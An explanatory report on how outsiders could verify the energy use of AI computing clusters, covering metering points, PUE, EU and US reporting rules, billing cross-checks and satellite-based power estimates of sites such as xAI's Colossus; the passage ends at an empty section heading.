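# Verifying the energy use of AI computing clusters without giving outsiders control

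## What an outside check of AI energy use has to establish

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres, which hold thousands of specialised chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Most of these chips are GPUs, and a group of them working together is called a cluster. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both use a lot of electricity. A meter on a cable that supplies this electricity can give people outside the company some evidence of what happens inside the data centre.

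An outside check of AI energy use involves an operator, the company or state that runs the cluster, and a verifier, the auditor, regulator or treaty inspector who checks the operator's statements. (Some papers, including *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, call the operator the "prover".) *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board on how outsiders could confirm what AI developers do, lists the energy consumption of AI chips among the things a verification system could track. The hard part is giving the verifier figures it can believe without letting it change, stop or copy anything in the cluster.

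In 2026, people want such checks for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* explains that grid planners can see a site's total load but not how it divides between computing and cooling. A heatwave raises the cooling load and a new model release raises the computing load, so planners who cannot tell the two apart may schedule too much or too little generation. Environmental regulators want annual totals. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment report their energy use every year, and governments use the figures to judge efficiency, the share of renewable energy and the reuse of waste heat.

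Others have agreements on AI development in mind. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but did not call for a slowdown itself, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to the text that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories reasoned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the companies, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), to agree on a pacing framework immediately. Countries may refuse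 to limit themselves if they cannot check their rivals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count sensors such as power meters among six possible layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over a period. One kilowatt drawn for one hour is one kilowatt-hour, and one watt drawn for one second is one joule. Electricity bills are based mostly on energy, while grid operators, who must keep the grid running from minute to minute, care about power.

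Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, transformers lower the voltage, and transfer switchgear selects between the main supply, any second supply and the backup generators. A meter at the site's input measures all the electricity the building takes from that supply, but it cannot separate computing from cooling, and it misses electricity that enters anywhere else. The European Commission therefore requires a measurement point at every supply, including backup generators. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI company xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits at its Colossus site in Tennessee before the site had its full grid connection, and outsiders found out only when civil society groups commissioned flights over it. A meter on the grid connection would not have recorded the electricity those turbines supplied.

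After the switchgear, one branch of the supply feeds chillers, pumps, fans and lights, and the other feeds the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that keeps the computers running through an interruption. Computing equipment is usually metered at the UPS output. A meter there excludes cooling but counts heat losses in the transformers and cables further along as "computing". Power distribution units (PDUs) then split the supply among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A meter on the PDU's output excludes the PDU's own losses, and a meter at the rack or server also excludes losses in the last stretch of cable. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) treat these positions as three categories of measurement. Meters at different positions also differ in accuracy. The US Department of Energy's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017)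 puts utility meters within 1 percent and the built-in meters of UPSs and PDUs within a few percent.

Even a reading taken at the server includes ordinary processors, memory and fans along with the GPUs. Isolating one GPU requires a sensor on the cables that feed its circuit board, and that sensor does not measure any other GPU in the building. GPUs also produce telemetry, measurements that a machine reports about itself, such as power, temperature and load. Telemetry is cheap and detailed, but it passes through chips and software that the operator controls.

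Batteries between the chips and a meter can charge when the chips draw less power and discharge when they draw more, so the meter records a steadier load than the chips' own. The energy total over a month hardly changes, apart from what the batteries lose.

The standard way to relate the site's reading to the computers' reading is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If the computing equipment draws a steady 100 MW and the PUE is 1.2, the whole site draws an average of 120 MW.

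- Site power: 100 MW × 1.2 = 120 MW
- Site energy in a day: 120 MW × 24 h = 2,880 MWh
- Computing equipment's share: 100 MW × 24 h = 2,400 MWh

The remaining 480 MWh goes to cooling, electrical losses and lighting. A PUE of 1.2 would fall in the second-best of seven grades in the draft label scheme in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026). For scale, Colossus draws 150 MW from the grid.

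A verifier who knows only that a site draws 120 MW has to assume a power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total site power to computing power, to estimate how much of it goes to computing. A PUE of 1.1 implies 109 MW of computing, while 1.25 implies 96 MW, and the 13 MW difference is enough to power a sizeable cluster. PUE also depends on where computing power is measured. If the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) delivers 100 MW, the PUE measured at its output is 1.2. If 3 percent of that output is lost before it reaches the servers, they receive 97 MW and the PUE measured there is about 1.24. A good PUE also doesn't show that the computers did anything useful, since the power drawn by idle servers still counts as computing power.

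### Energy, kind of work, amount of computing

A cluster's total energy use is the easiest thing for a verifier to establish. This requires reliable meters on every electricity supply and some assurance that no other supply exists, but no knowledge of what the chips were doing. Even a rough figure can be useful. Harack and colleagues observe that site-level power reveals very little about the computing inside but can help expose a data centre that a state has failed to declare.

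Identifying the kind of work that used the energy requires more than a daily total. The 2,880 MWh in the example could come from a steady 120 MW, or from twelve hours at 140 MW and twelve at 100 MW. A verifier needs power readings from moment to moment, and needs to know the pattern each kind of work produces. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs compute together, pause to exchange results, and compute again. The site's power rises and falls with them about once a second, a rhythm known as the iteration cadence. Inference serves requests that arrive irregularly, so its power fluctuates without a steady rhythm. Harack and colleagues thought that even detailed readings from inside a data centre could not yet identify workloads reliably. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since presented a detector that picks out the training rhythm in simulated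 readings from a whole site. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger the detector, because it responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself.

The amount of computing is harder again. A verifier who knows the energy, and even the kind of work, still has to know what each operation cost. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relation as

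P = r × F + P₀

where P is the power, F the number of arithmetic operations per second, r the energy each operation takes, and P₀ the overhead that does no arithmetic. The meter gives P alone. The operator influences everything on the other side, since r depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where the data sit in memory and the voltage. A low r with many operations draws the same power as a high r with few.

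The uncertainty is large enough to matter for real rules. The example's computing equipment uses 2,400 MWh a day, or 8.64 × 10¹² joules. That is enough for about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations if each uses two picojoules (trillionths of a joule), overhead included, and twice as many if each uses one. A former US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The cluster would pass that threshold after about 23 days in the first case and 12 in the second, but the meter readings would be identical.

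Verifiers can narrow the range by combining meter readings with the computing jobs the operator says it is running. They add up the declared jobs, rerun parts of a sample to check them, and compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how these totals can differ even when the operator is honest. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator may declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the hardware performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

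### What the verifier may do

A verifier's access depends on which of three rights it holds over a piece of equipment. Home heating provides an everyday example of each.

A read right is permission only to receive measurements. A tenant who can look at the gas meter through a glass panel has this right. A control right is permission to change how equipment runs, such as by turning down a thermostat or shutting off a boiler. In a cluster, the holder could cap a server's power or switch it off. An administrative right is permission to create accounts, change other people's permissions, or replace the software and settings of the measurement or management system. A landlord who owns the master account of a smart thermostat has this right, and can lock the tenant out or change what the display shows.

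The differences between these rights matter to operators. A verifier with a control right over the cluster could halt a training run by mistake or under political pressure, and an intruder who stole the verifier's password could halt one too. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An administrative right is worse for the operator because its holder can grant itself the other two rights.

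Control of the meter is separate from control of the cluster, so a verifier can administer the meter and vouch for its readings without any control over the servers. If the operator administers the meter instead, the verifier sees only the readings the operator lets through. Even read-only access carries some risk for the operator, because frequent power readings can reveal more than total energy use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, in which even basic facts such as a cluster's location or capacity can reveal strategic information.

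### How far to trust the operator

How much equipment and access a check needs depends heavily on what the verifier assumes about the operator. An honest operator measures properly and reports what it finds, so its own meter and a reporting form are enough.

A careless operator makes mistakes without meaning to deceive. It forgets to count a generator, measures at the UPS when the rules require the PDU, or lets a meter drift out of calibration. Records and spot checks catch most of these errors, and the European Commission's rule that operators keep a list of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years is useful partly for this reason. Kimpson and colleagues describe a slightly different middle case, an operator that trains a model contrary to its declaration but doesn't try to hide it.

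An operator that wants to conceal its energy use knows how the check works and tries to defeat it. Audits of AI companies face the same range of behavior, from honesty to deliberate deception, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for them. At the first level, auditors mostly accept the company's statements. At the second, they can find negligence but still assume that nobody is deceiving them. The third level catches most concealment, and the fourth is meant to detect the deliberate deception that a treaty partner would have to plan for. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. A grid planner can usually rely on one of the lower levels, but states that limit each other's AI development would need the fourth.

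To guard against concealment, the verifier needs a trusted meter whose readings the operator cannot alter or forge. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier buys, installs and owns the meter, and that any tampering leaves a trace. But the operator still controls everything behind the meter, and can reschedule jobs, mix training with other work, or add batteries. These tactics can't hide much energy use, because the electricity still has to pass through the metered cable. They can hide how power use varies over time, though, and if a battery were large enough to level the load completely, a passive meter's readings would not reveal what kind of work the cluster was doing.

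## Energy reports to governments in the European Union and the United States

A government can most simply learn how much energy a data centre uses by asking the operator. Once a year, the operator reads its own meters and sends in the totals, so no official has to visit the building or touch a machine. The European Union has collected such reports since 2024, and the United States plans to begin in 2027. The reports give a government the right to read a few annual figures but no right to control the data centre. Their weakness is that the operator both owns the meters and reports the readings.

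### What European operators report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires member states to make data centre operators publish information on their energy performance, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. The European Commission set out the details in Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 in March 2024. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May from 2025. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so electricity that a cluster uses in January can go unreported for more than fifteen months.

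The 500 kW threshold applies to the total rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment in a building, and whoever runs the building must report. In a colocation data centre, tenants install their own servers in space that a landlord supplies with power and cooling. The landlord reports for the whole building and may collect the tenants' figures anonymously. An AI developer renting space for clusters in four such buildings would file nothing, and the reporting form has no field for its name.

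Operators report the site's total energy use and the energy used by its computing equipment, the two figures that matter most for an outside energy check. They also report the equipment's installed power and the site's floor area, water use, reused waste heat, renewable energy, storage capacity and data traffic. They include a performance rating for their servers, which they can take from a table of ordinary processors. None of these figures counts GPUs or separates AI from other computing.

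Each member state can see the reports from its own territory, and the European Commission can see all of them. Everyone else gets totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. The database breaks the averages down by size or type of data centre only where at least three sites are in that category. The Commission set no such minimum for a country's total energy use. If only two sites in a small country reported, each operator could subtract its own consumption from the national total and learn its competitor's.

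### The dispute over secrecy

Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep every figure for an individual data centre confidential. It also classifies these figures in advance as information affecting commercial interests, which gives authorities grounds to refuse freedom-of-information requests.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, traced the confidentiality clause to industry. The Commission's draft of December 2023 provided for publishing the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope each proposed the same additional article, which would also exempt the data from freedom-of-information requests. The Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

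Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected to the blanket presumption and argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. The EU directive on environmental information, which the clause cites, also requires authorities to weigh the public interest in each case before withholding commercial secrets, and it bars them from using commercial secrecy to withhold information on emissions. It is arguable whether a site's electricity use counts as information on emissions, because backup generators emit on the premises but the emissions from grid electricity occur at power stations elsewhere.

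Operators do have a reason to keep these figures private, because anyone who saw a site's annual computing energy and its installed power could work out how busy the site was. If the equipment was rated at 150 MW and used 876,000 MWh in a year, it ran at about two-thirds of its rating on average. A competitor or a customer negotiating a price would like to know that.

The Commission's internal argument for secrecy is more practical. According to Schmidt and Joyner, officials fear that operators would stop reporting if each site's figures were public. But only 36 percent of eligible data centres, around 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of the submitted data accurate and reliable. Compliance has therefore been poor even with secrecy, although these figures don't show whether publication would have made it worse.

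In October 2026, four Greek members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether it would publish power, energy and water figures for each facility and protect only truly sensitive information, according to iEnergeia's *Ευρωβουλευτές ΠΑΣΟΚ προς Κομισιόν*. On 10 November, in the Parliament's industry committee, the Spanish Social Democrat Nicolás González Casares called for consumption figures for every site, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*.

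### Public labels without outside verification

A labelling scheme prompted these questions. The European Commission published it on 21 September 2026 as the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Each site that reports would get an electronic label with a grade from A to G for energy efficiency and another for water. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still object during a scrutiny period, and both were examining the text in November.

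The label would not show how much electricity a site uses. According to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek account of the adopted text, all site-level figures except those on the label stay confidential. Data centres that serve only defence and civil protection do not have to report. A state that wanted to keep an AI cluster out of the database could try to run it as a defence site.

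Even so, an energy grade could help outsiders, who can estimate a site's total power without data from the operator, work out how much of that power goes to computing. In the draft bands of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), grade B covers a PUE above 1.15 and up to 1.25. A B-rated site that draws 120 MW on average would then use between 96 and 104 MW for computing.

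The scheme does not require outside verification. Member states get time to check the submissions before the database issues the labels. The Commission may consider certification or verification of the reported data when it reviews the scheme, by the end of 2028. Until then, the checks are mostly automatic. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would have the database run logical tests on each entry and warn the user of likely errors. Such tests can catch a misplaced decimal point or a PUE below 1, which is physically impossible, but not false figures that are consistent with each other.

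The label also gives operators more reason to report overly favorable figures. The law firm Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to use it (*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026), and the Commission intends to draw on it in later legislation. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*. If a poor grade could one day lead an operator to lose a loan or a contract, an unaudited figure would be much weaker evidence.

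Small choices about metering can already change a grade. A revised draft from July 2026 moved the measurement of computing energy to the rack. Measuring closer to the servers raises the PUE, as in the earlier example, although Linklaters expects the move to improve PUE values. With the same 3 percent loss, a site with a PUE of 1.22 at the UPS output would have a PUE of about 1.26 at the rack and drop from B to C without any change in the building.

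### Energy figures for AI models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation (Article 53). This must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption" (Annex XI). Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may request the figure, as may the competent authorities of the member states, but the provider does not have to publish it. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documents that need not mention energy. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, request only data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. If a provider answers a request from the Commission with incorrect or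 misleading information, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The penalty is serious, but the energy figure is loosely defined. The annex does not specify whether a provider should include the energy used for cooling, failed training runs or inference. Providers report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, on the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The Act lets the Commission prescribe measurement methods so that figures from different providers become comparable and verifiable.

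The more serious difficulty is that a provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. A provider that declares 10²⁶ operations and assumes two picojoules for each would report about 56,000 MWh. The declared energy would agree perfectly with the declared computing because the provider derived one from the other. An official can therefore use the energy figure to check the computing figure only if the energy was measured with a meter.

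The Commission could compare the two sets of reports, since it holds the site figures and its AI Office can request the model figures. If a provider declared 56,000 MWh for a training run, but the building where it claimed to have trained the model reported only 40,000 MWh of computing energy for that year, then at least one figure would be wrong or some of the training would have taken place elsewhere. Neither law requires the Commission to make this comparison, and to do so it would need to know where each model was trained. The comparison would work badly in shared buildings, where the site's total is usually large enough to be consistent with almost any claim about one tenant.

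### The American surveys

In the United States, the task falls to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy. In early 2024 it made its first attempt to survey a kind of data centre, which failed in court. The survey was mandatory for cryptocurrency miners, who run large halls of computers to earn digital currency. Federal agencies normally have to invite public comment before sending businesses a new form, but EIA had obtained emergency approval to skip that step.

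The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in February 2024. They complained that the survey was rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. EIA settled about a week later, dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received. The settlement left open whether the government may ask computing companies about their energy use, because the judge had based the order on the use of the emergency shortcut.

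EIA has moved more slowly since. On 25 March 2026 it announced three voluntary pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It asked 196 companies to report on at least one data centre each in the region. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling. Because a company with ten sites could report on just one, the pilots could not produce a reliable regional total, though they could test whether operators understood the questions.

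In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a reply from EIA announcing plans for a mandatory survey, as Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had requested. The formal proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, on 27 November 2026. Starting in 2027, EIA would send Form EIA-872 once a year to every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents. Each would spend just under nine hours on the form, according to the calculation in Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

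The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 explains in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that the survey covers standalone buildings and clearly separated areas of larger ones, along with their cooling and backup power. It also covers campuses whose buildings share a power and cooling network.

Despite the reply to the senators, the notice leaves open whether operators would have to answer. It also does not list the questions, so it is unclear whether EIA would ask for computing energy separately from the site's total. EIA is accepting comments until 26 January 2027. The form then needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring the form until it has a valid approval number.

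EIA plans to publish only aggregate figures and would hold individual answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. This law protects operators differently from the EU's commercial secrecy clause. EIA promises respondents that it will use their answers only for statistics, and an employee who deliberately discloses them commits a crime. An environmental regulator could not obtain a site's answers to build a case against its operator, nor could an official obtain them to check compliance with an agreement on AI.

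Some outsiders can get access to confidential EIA data for statistical research. According to PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data*, applicants must first complete security steps that may include a background check, and EIA expects about 20 applicants a year. An approved researcher has a read right in the strict sense, since the data come from a government file and the researcher has no access to the operator's equipment.

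California's state law SB 253, passed in 2023, requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, including those from the electricity they buy. It also provides for an independent firm to check the figures, which goes further than either the EU's labels or the proposed federal survey. But companies report their total emissions in tonnes of greenhouse gas, so a reader can't work out the energy use of any one cluster from the figures.

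### What would reveal a false report

Suppose the operator of the 120 MW site from the earlier example wanted to hide a fifth of its energy use. It could lower both of its main figures by the same proportion:

- True figures for the year: 1,051,200 MWh in total, of which 876,000 MWh for computing
- Reported figures: 840,960 MWh in total, of which 700,800 MWh for computing
- PUE in both cases: 1.2

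An automatic test would not catch an operator that under-reports its computing energy. An official could compare the reported energy with the installed power, but this only exposes figures that are too high for the equipment, because a figure that is too low looks like a site with spare capacity. To catch the operator, someone would have to inspect its measurement records, hear from an employee, or find a second figure that the operator did not supply.

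The electricity company has such a figure because it bills the site from its own meter, and it would lose money if it recorded too little. The meter's 1 percent margin of error is about 10,500 MWh a year for this site. The operator in the example is hiding 210,240 MWh, so a single comparison with the year's bills would expose the gap.

Neither the EU nor the United States routinely compares data centre operators' energy reports with the records of the companies that supply their electricity. The EU's reporting rules do not require grid companies to confirm what operators report, although a member state could request the records under its own law. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration already runs ten surveys of the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). The main annual survey, Form 861, collects each utility's sales by broad class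 of customer, so a data centre's electricity use is counted together with that of shops and offices.

商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that would make EIA add computing sites to Form 861. It also reports that federal regulators have approved a requirement for utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, including in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Such a register could also reveal a large site that had not answered the survey.

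In its long-running survey of commercial buildings, EIA has asked energy suppliers for a building's records when the respondent's answers were missing or implausible. The data centre survey would belong to the same programme, so EIA could plausibly do the same there.

Billing records have gaps, however. They omit power from on-site turbines like xAI's, although the gas supplier's bills could account for part of it. One meter may serve a campus of several data centres that each report separately, or an office building with a data centre in the basement. A site may also buy from more than one supplier, so an inspector would need to know of every contract before relying on a match between the bills and the reported energy use.

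An electricity bill also can't be used to check the split between computing and cooling. The same operator could report its total honestly but overstate its computing energy as 914,100 MWh instead of 876,000. This would lower its reported PUE from 1.2 to 1.15 and raise its energy grade from B to A, while the total still matched the bill. The overstatement is a little over 4 percent, close to the error of the meters built into many UPSs and PDUs, so the operator could plausibly blame the equipment. To detect it, an inspector would have to read or recalibrate the meters inside the building.

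Secrecy also limits who can make the comparison. If the EU published each site's annual total, a grid company could notice that it had delivered more electricity than the operator reported, and a local authority that knew the size of the connection could notice the discrepancy too. Under the present rules, neither sees the operator's figure, so the check depends on officials who have the legal power to obtain the bills and the time to read them.

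Billing records would be even weaker evidence under an agreement between rival states. They are useful in ordinary regulation because the utility and the operator have opposing interests. A government that wanted to hide a training run could dictate the operator's report and make the bills match it, either by owning the utility or by ordering it to alter them.

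## Estimating a data centre's power from outside the site

Anyone with a good satellite image can count a large data centre's cooling units and estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. A government that owns the utility can falsify an electricity bill to match a false report, but it can't easily hide this equipment. The method doesn't require the operator's cooperation or give the verifier any control over the site.

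### Counting the fans

The research group Epoch AI has estimated the power of 99 large AI data centres, most in the United States. It usually learns of a site from the news, a company announcement or a database, then looks for it in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming supply.

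The analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Two formulas then give the power capacity of the computing equipment and of the whole site:

- Computing capacity = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
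- Site capacity = computing capacity × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also have to remove. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity rather than the average over time. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A calculation from the towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, gives about 212 MW. In other comparisons, such as with estimates based on the number of chips, the cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these reference values, so it may be less accurate at new sites. The product specifications suggest that the true cooling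 capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the units.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means roughly 71 to 140 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside that range. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

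### Substations, permits and heat

A substation's size gives some indication of how much power it can deliver, which offers a second way to estimate a site's power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tried this at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of one substation, 150 MW. Another looked about the same size from above, so the analyst estimated that it was also 150 MW, which matched the additional supply the utility had announced. Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, believes from later images that this second substation is finished, which would bring the site's grid supply to 300 MW. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for Colossus ranged more widely, from about 200 to 500 MW, but the substation estimate was narrower only because the utility had published a figure for a similar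 substation nearby. The method is also limited because some substations are inside buildings and some supply neighbours too.

Permits often contain figures that help estimate a data centre's power. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity indicates the site's peak power. The largest AI data centres increasingly install less, so this method would underestimate their peak power. Permits also describe plans, which companies may change or abandon, and not every local government publishes its permits.

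Outsiders can also compare an image of a site with its permit. The flights over Colossus exposed xAI's 20 unpermitted turbines in this way. The company began removing them after public complaints, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 2025, fewer than the 15 that xAI's permit allowed.

An ordinary photograph can show a turbine but usually not whether it is running. A thermal camera can help because a working generator is hotter than an idle one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge when a data centre has started operating. Thermal images from satellites have been too coarse for much of this work, but HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can resolve details down to 3.5 metres. A verifier still couldn't determine a generator's precise output in megawatts from its heat.

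Moving equipment can also indicate that a site is operating. In Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, analysts judged a building at Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia to be operational partly because some of its cooling fans left coloured motion traces in a satellite image. They estimated the site's computing capacity at 170 MW.

### The case of Colossus 2

xAI's next data centre in Memphis, Colossus 2, which now belongs to SpaceXAI, shows how the evidence fits together. In January 2026 Elon Musk claimed that the site had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling there, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The company's filing for its stock-market listing later supported the lower figure. It described a first cluster of about 210 MW and a second of 220 MW, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the completion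 of the second to April.

By June, Epoch AI had three figures for the site:

- Cooling equipment: enough for about 850 MW of computing
- Gas turbines: enough for about 900 MW of computing
- Company filing: about 830 MW for the GPU servers alone

Epoch AI settled on 946 MW, which was still its estimate in September. It multiplied the filing's 830 MW by 1.14, its usual allowance for computing equipment other than the GPU servers. The best-known outside estimate of Colossus 2 is therefore based on the company's own number, with the images used as a check. The cooling and turbine figures are 5 to 10 percent lower, which is good agreement for this method. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW.

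SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* noted that an image of the site showed neither turbines nor a substation, because xAI had put its power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. An analyst who looked only for a power supply on the site might have concluded that the site could not run many chips, although the chillers beside the building suggested that it could.

None of these methods reveals which chips are inside. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised its figures for a Huawei site in Wuhu after changing its view of the chips there, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing performance fell by almost half.

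### From capacity to a year's energy

Capacity is the most a site can draw, and few sites draw that much all the time. To estimate energy use, an outsider also has to guess how hard the equipment works. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, a Harvard-led team, did this for 403 hyperscale data centres, which are very large sites run by or for the big cloud and internet companies. Their paper, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, appeared as a first draft in February 2026 and in final form in *Nature Sustainability* in November.

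The team started with 675 candidate sites from the data vendor Baxtel and confirmed 403 with satellite images and maps of building footprints, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. It then used a simple formula:

Energy = capacity × hours in the year × utilisation

The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW and a total capacity of about 16,080 MW. At a utilisation (average draw as a share of capacity) of 0.58, they would use 16,080 MW × 8,760 h × 0.58, or about 82 million MWh a year. This is 82 terawatt-hours (TWh), about 1.8 percent of US electricity consumption.

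Nobody measured the utilisation at these sites. The February draft assumed 0.663 for all of them. A June version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), replaced this with four scenarios from 0.48 to 0.70 and took 0.58 as the central one. The estimates changed as follows:

| Version | Electricity (TWh) | CO₂ (million tonnes) | CO₂ per kWh compared with the US average |
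|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 draft | 94 | more than 52 | 52% higher |
| June 2026 preprint | 82 (range 68–99) | 45 (range 37–54) | 48% higher |
| November 2026, published | 82 (range 68–99) | 25.7 (range 21–31) | 10% lower |

The new utilisation figure lowered the energy estimate by about 12 percent. The emissions estimate fell much further, and most of that drop came after June, while the electricity total and fuel mix stayed the same. The June figures for emissions per kilowatt-hour look too high for that mix. In PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, the preprint attributed about 14 percent of the sites' electricity to coal and 46 percent to gas. Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour and gas plants about 400, so the mix should produce around 320 grams. The preprint gave 535, and the published version gives 325 for Virginia. The November figures are therefore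 the better ones to quote for emissions, and they reverse the earlier finding that these sites ran on unusually dirty electricity.

Gianluca Guidi, the lead author, called the energy total "a floor estimate" in Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026). That description is fair nationally because the study left out many data centres. In Virginia, the 142 sites it covered used the equivalent of about 15 percent of the electricity sold in the state, while the utility Dominion Energy says data centres bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. The two percentages cover different years, areas and kinds of data centre, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the study missed a good deal of electricity use.

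For any one site, however, the estimate could just as easily be too high. A site of average size would use 168,000 MWh a year at the lowest utilisation and 245,000 MWh at the highest, and the formula gives no way to tell which is closer. Errors at individual sites partly cancel out in a national total, but a verifier checking a single operator can't rely on that.

### Looking for undeclared sites

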